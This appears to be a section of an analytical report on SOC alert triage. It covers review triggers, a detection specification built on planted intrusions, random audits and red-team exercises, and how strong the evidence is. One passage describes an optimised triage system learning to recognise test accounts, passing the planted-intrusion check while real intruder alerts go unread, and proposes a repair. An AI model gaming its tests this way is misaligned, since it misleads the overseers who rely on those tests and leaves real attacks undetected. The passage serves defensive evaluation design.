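A SOC's idea of which alerts deserve escalation changes over time, and *REFINE* (2026) criticises existing triage systems for using fixed policies. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* suggests updating the costs of errors every quarter. Some events should prompt a review sooner:

- **A new type of attack.** A floor covers only the attacks in the test, so the SOC should add the new type and measure detection again.
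- **A muted or narrowed rule.** Staff should replay the attacks that the rule used to catch, and the change should expire unless someone renews it.
- **A fall in alerts without a known cause.** A sensor may have failed or an attacker may have disabled it.
- **A change of tools or data.** *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* took a detector trained at an Indonesian telecoms company and applied it to alerts from a health agency with a different SIEM. Its AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because several data fields were missing or meant something else.

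Someone who wanted to avoid a review could reduce alerts slowly. A fall of 1% a week would not stand out, but after a year the SOC would have 41% fewer alerts. The SOC should therefore compare each rule's alert count with its level at the last review.

A steady number of alerts doesn't prove that a detector still works either. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a recalibrated detector for industrial systems kept its false-positive rate on later data but could no longer detect attacks. Only a test with known attacks would have revealed the problem.

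### A specification for the running example

Suppose the SOC has ten analysts who can make 300 investigations a day, and it ranks the loose setting's 1,090 alerts by score. Its specification might read:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stop intrusions before they do serious damage, without disrupting ordinary work |
| Constraint | Each quarter, analysts recognise at least 54 of 60 planted intrusions within four hours, including at least seven of the ten of each type |
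| Quantity minimised | Hours that analysts spend investigating alerts |
| Audit | Each day, analysts investigate 20 random alerts that nobody read and 10 that software or a colleague closed |
| Withheld measure | Two red-team exercises a year, using techniques that the tuning staff have not seen |
| Owner | The SOC manager owns the objective; the company's risk office chooses the planted intrusions and runs the audit |
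| Review date | The first day of each quarter, or within a week of a trigger |

The figure of 54 allows for luck. A SOC that catches only 80% of such intrusions on average would reach it about 3% of the time. But a SOC that catches 90% on average would fail in about two quarters out of five, so a failure should lead to an investigation, not a lost bonus. Planting more intrusions would reduce both errors but take more of everyone's time.

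The audit takes a tenth of the analysts' capacity, or $600 a day at $20 an investigation. Analysts would read the top 270 alerts and leave 820, of which about 3.2% are real. The 20 unread alerts in the daily sample would reveal roughly 58 missed attack events a quarter, enough for a useful estimate. The audit would find as many attacks as reading further down the queue if the scores rank those 820 alerts no better than chance, and fewer if the ranking is better than that.

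A system optimised hard against this specification would learn to recognise the tests. If testers keep using the same accounts and computers, it can put every alert involving them at the top of the queue and discard most of the others. The SOC would recognise all 60 planted intrusions and analysts would spend very few hours, but alerts about real intruders would go unread. This can happen without anyone intending it. The AACT system at Sophos uses the share of past alerts about a user or machine that analysts investigated, and that share would soon be high for a test account. Arp and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a malware classifier trained on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. The address of Google's store was one of the classifier's five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

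The risk office can repair this by changing the constraint:

*Testers use ordinary accounts and machines that no earlier test has used, and the SOC removes their alerts from all training data and histories afterwards. Testers also carry out 600 harmless actions from the same accounts. If these raise clearly more alerts than ordinary activity does, the quarter's result is void.*

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 600 harmless actions should produce about 0.6 alerts. If they produce 20, the system is probably reacting to the testers. The repair adds work and doesn't help with techniques the risk office never thought of planting, though the red team and the audit may catch some of those.

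### Which devices have live evidence

Random checks of automatic closures have the best operational record, because Sophos used them while AACT was closing alerts for its clients. This shows that a large SOC can run such an audit, but not how many more attacks the SOC caught as a result.

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation* tested the cap on harmless escalations using recorded alerts from a production SOC. It also asked four analysts to review alerts without knowing how they had been selected, but its main comparison rested on only 22 escalations, too few to support a conclusion. The evidence for time-ordered testing and for deferral comes from recorded data and models. It is strong on how much shuffled tests exaggerate performance, but much weaker on whether proper testing makes a SOC safer.

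Paired metrics, review triggers, separate ownership and a strict minimum for detection in a SOC are based on practitioners' judgement and on arithmetic like that above, as are the guidelines from Hicks and colleagues. A SOC adopting them could test them with little effort by at first applying the specification to only half of its detection rules and comparing audited misses in the two halves.
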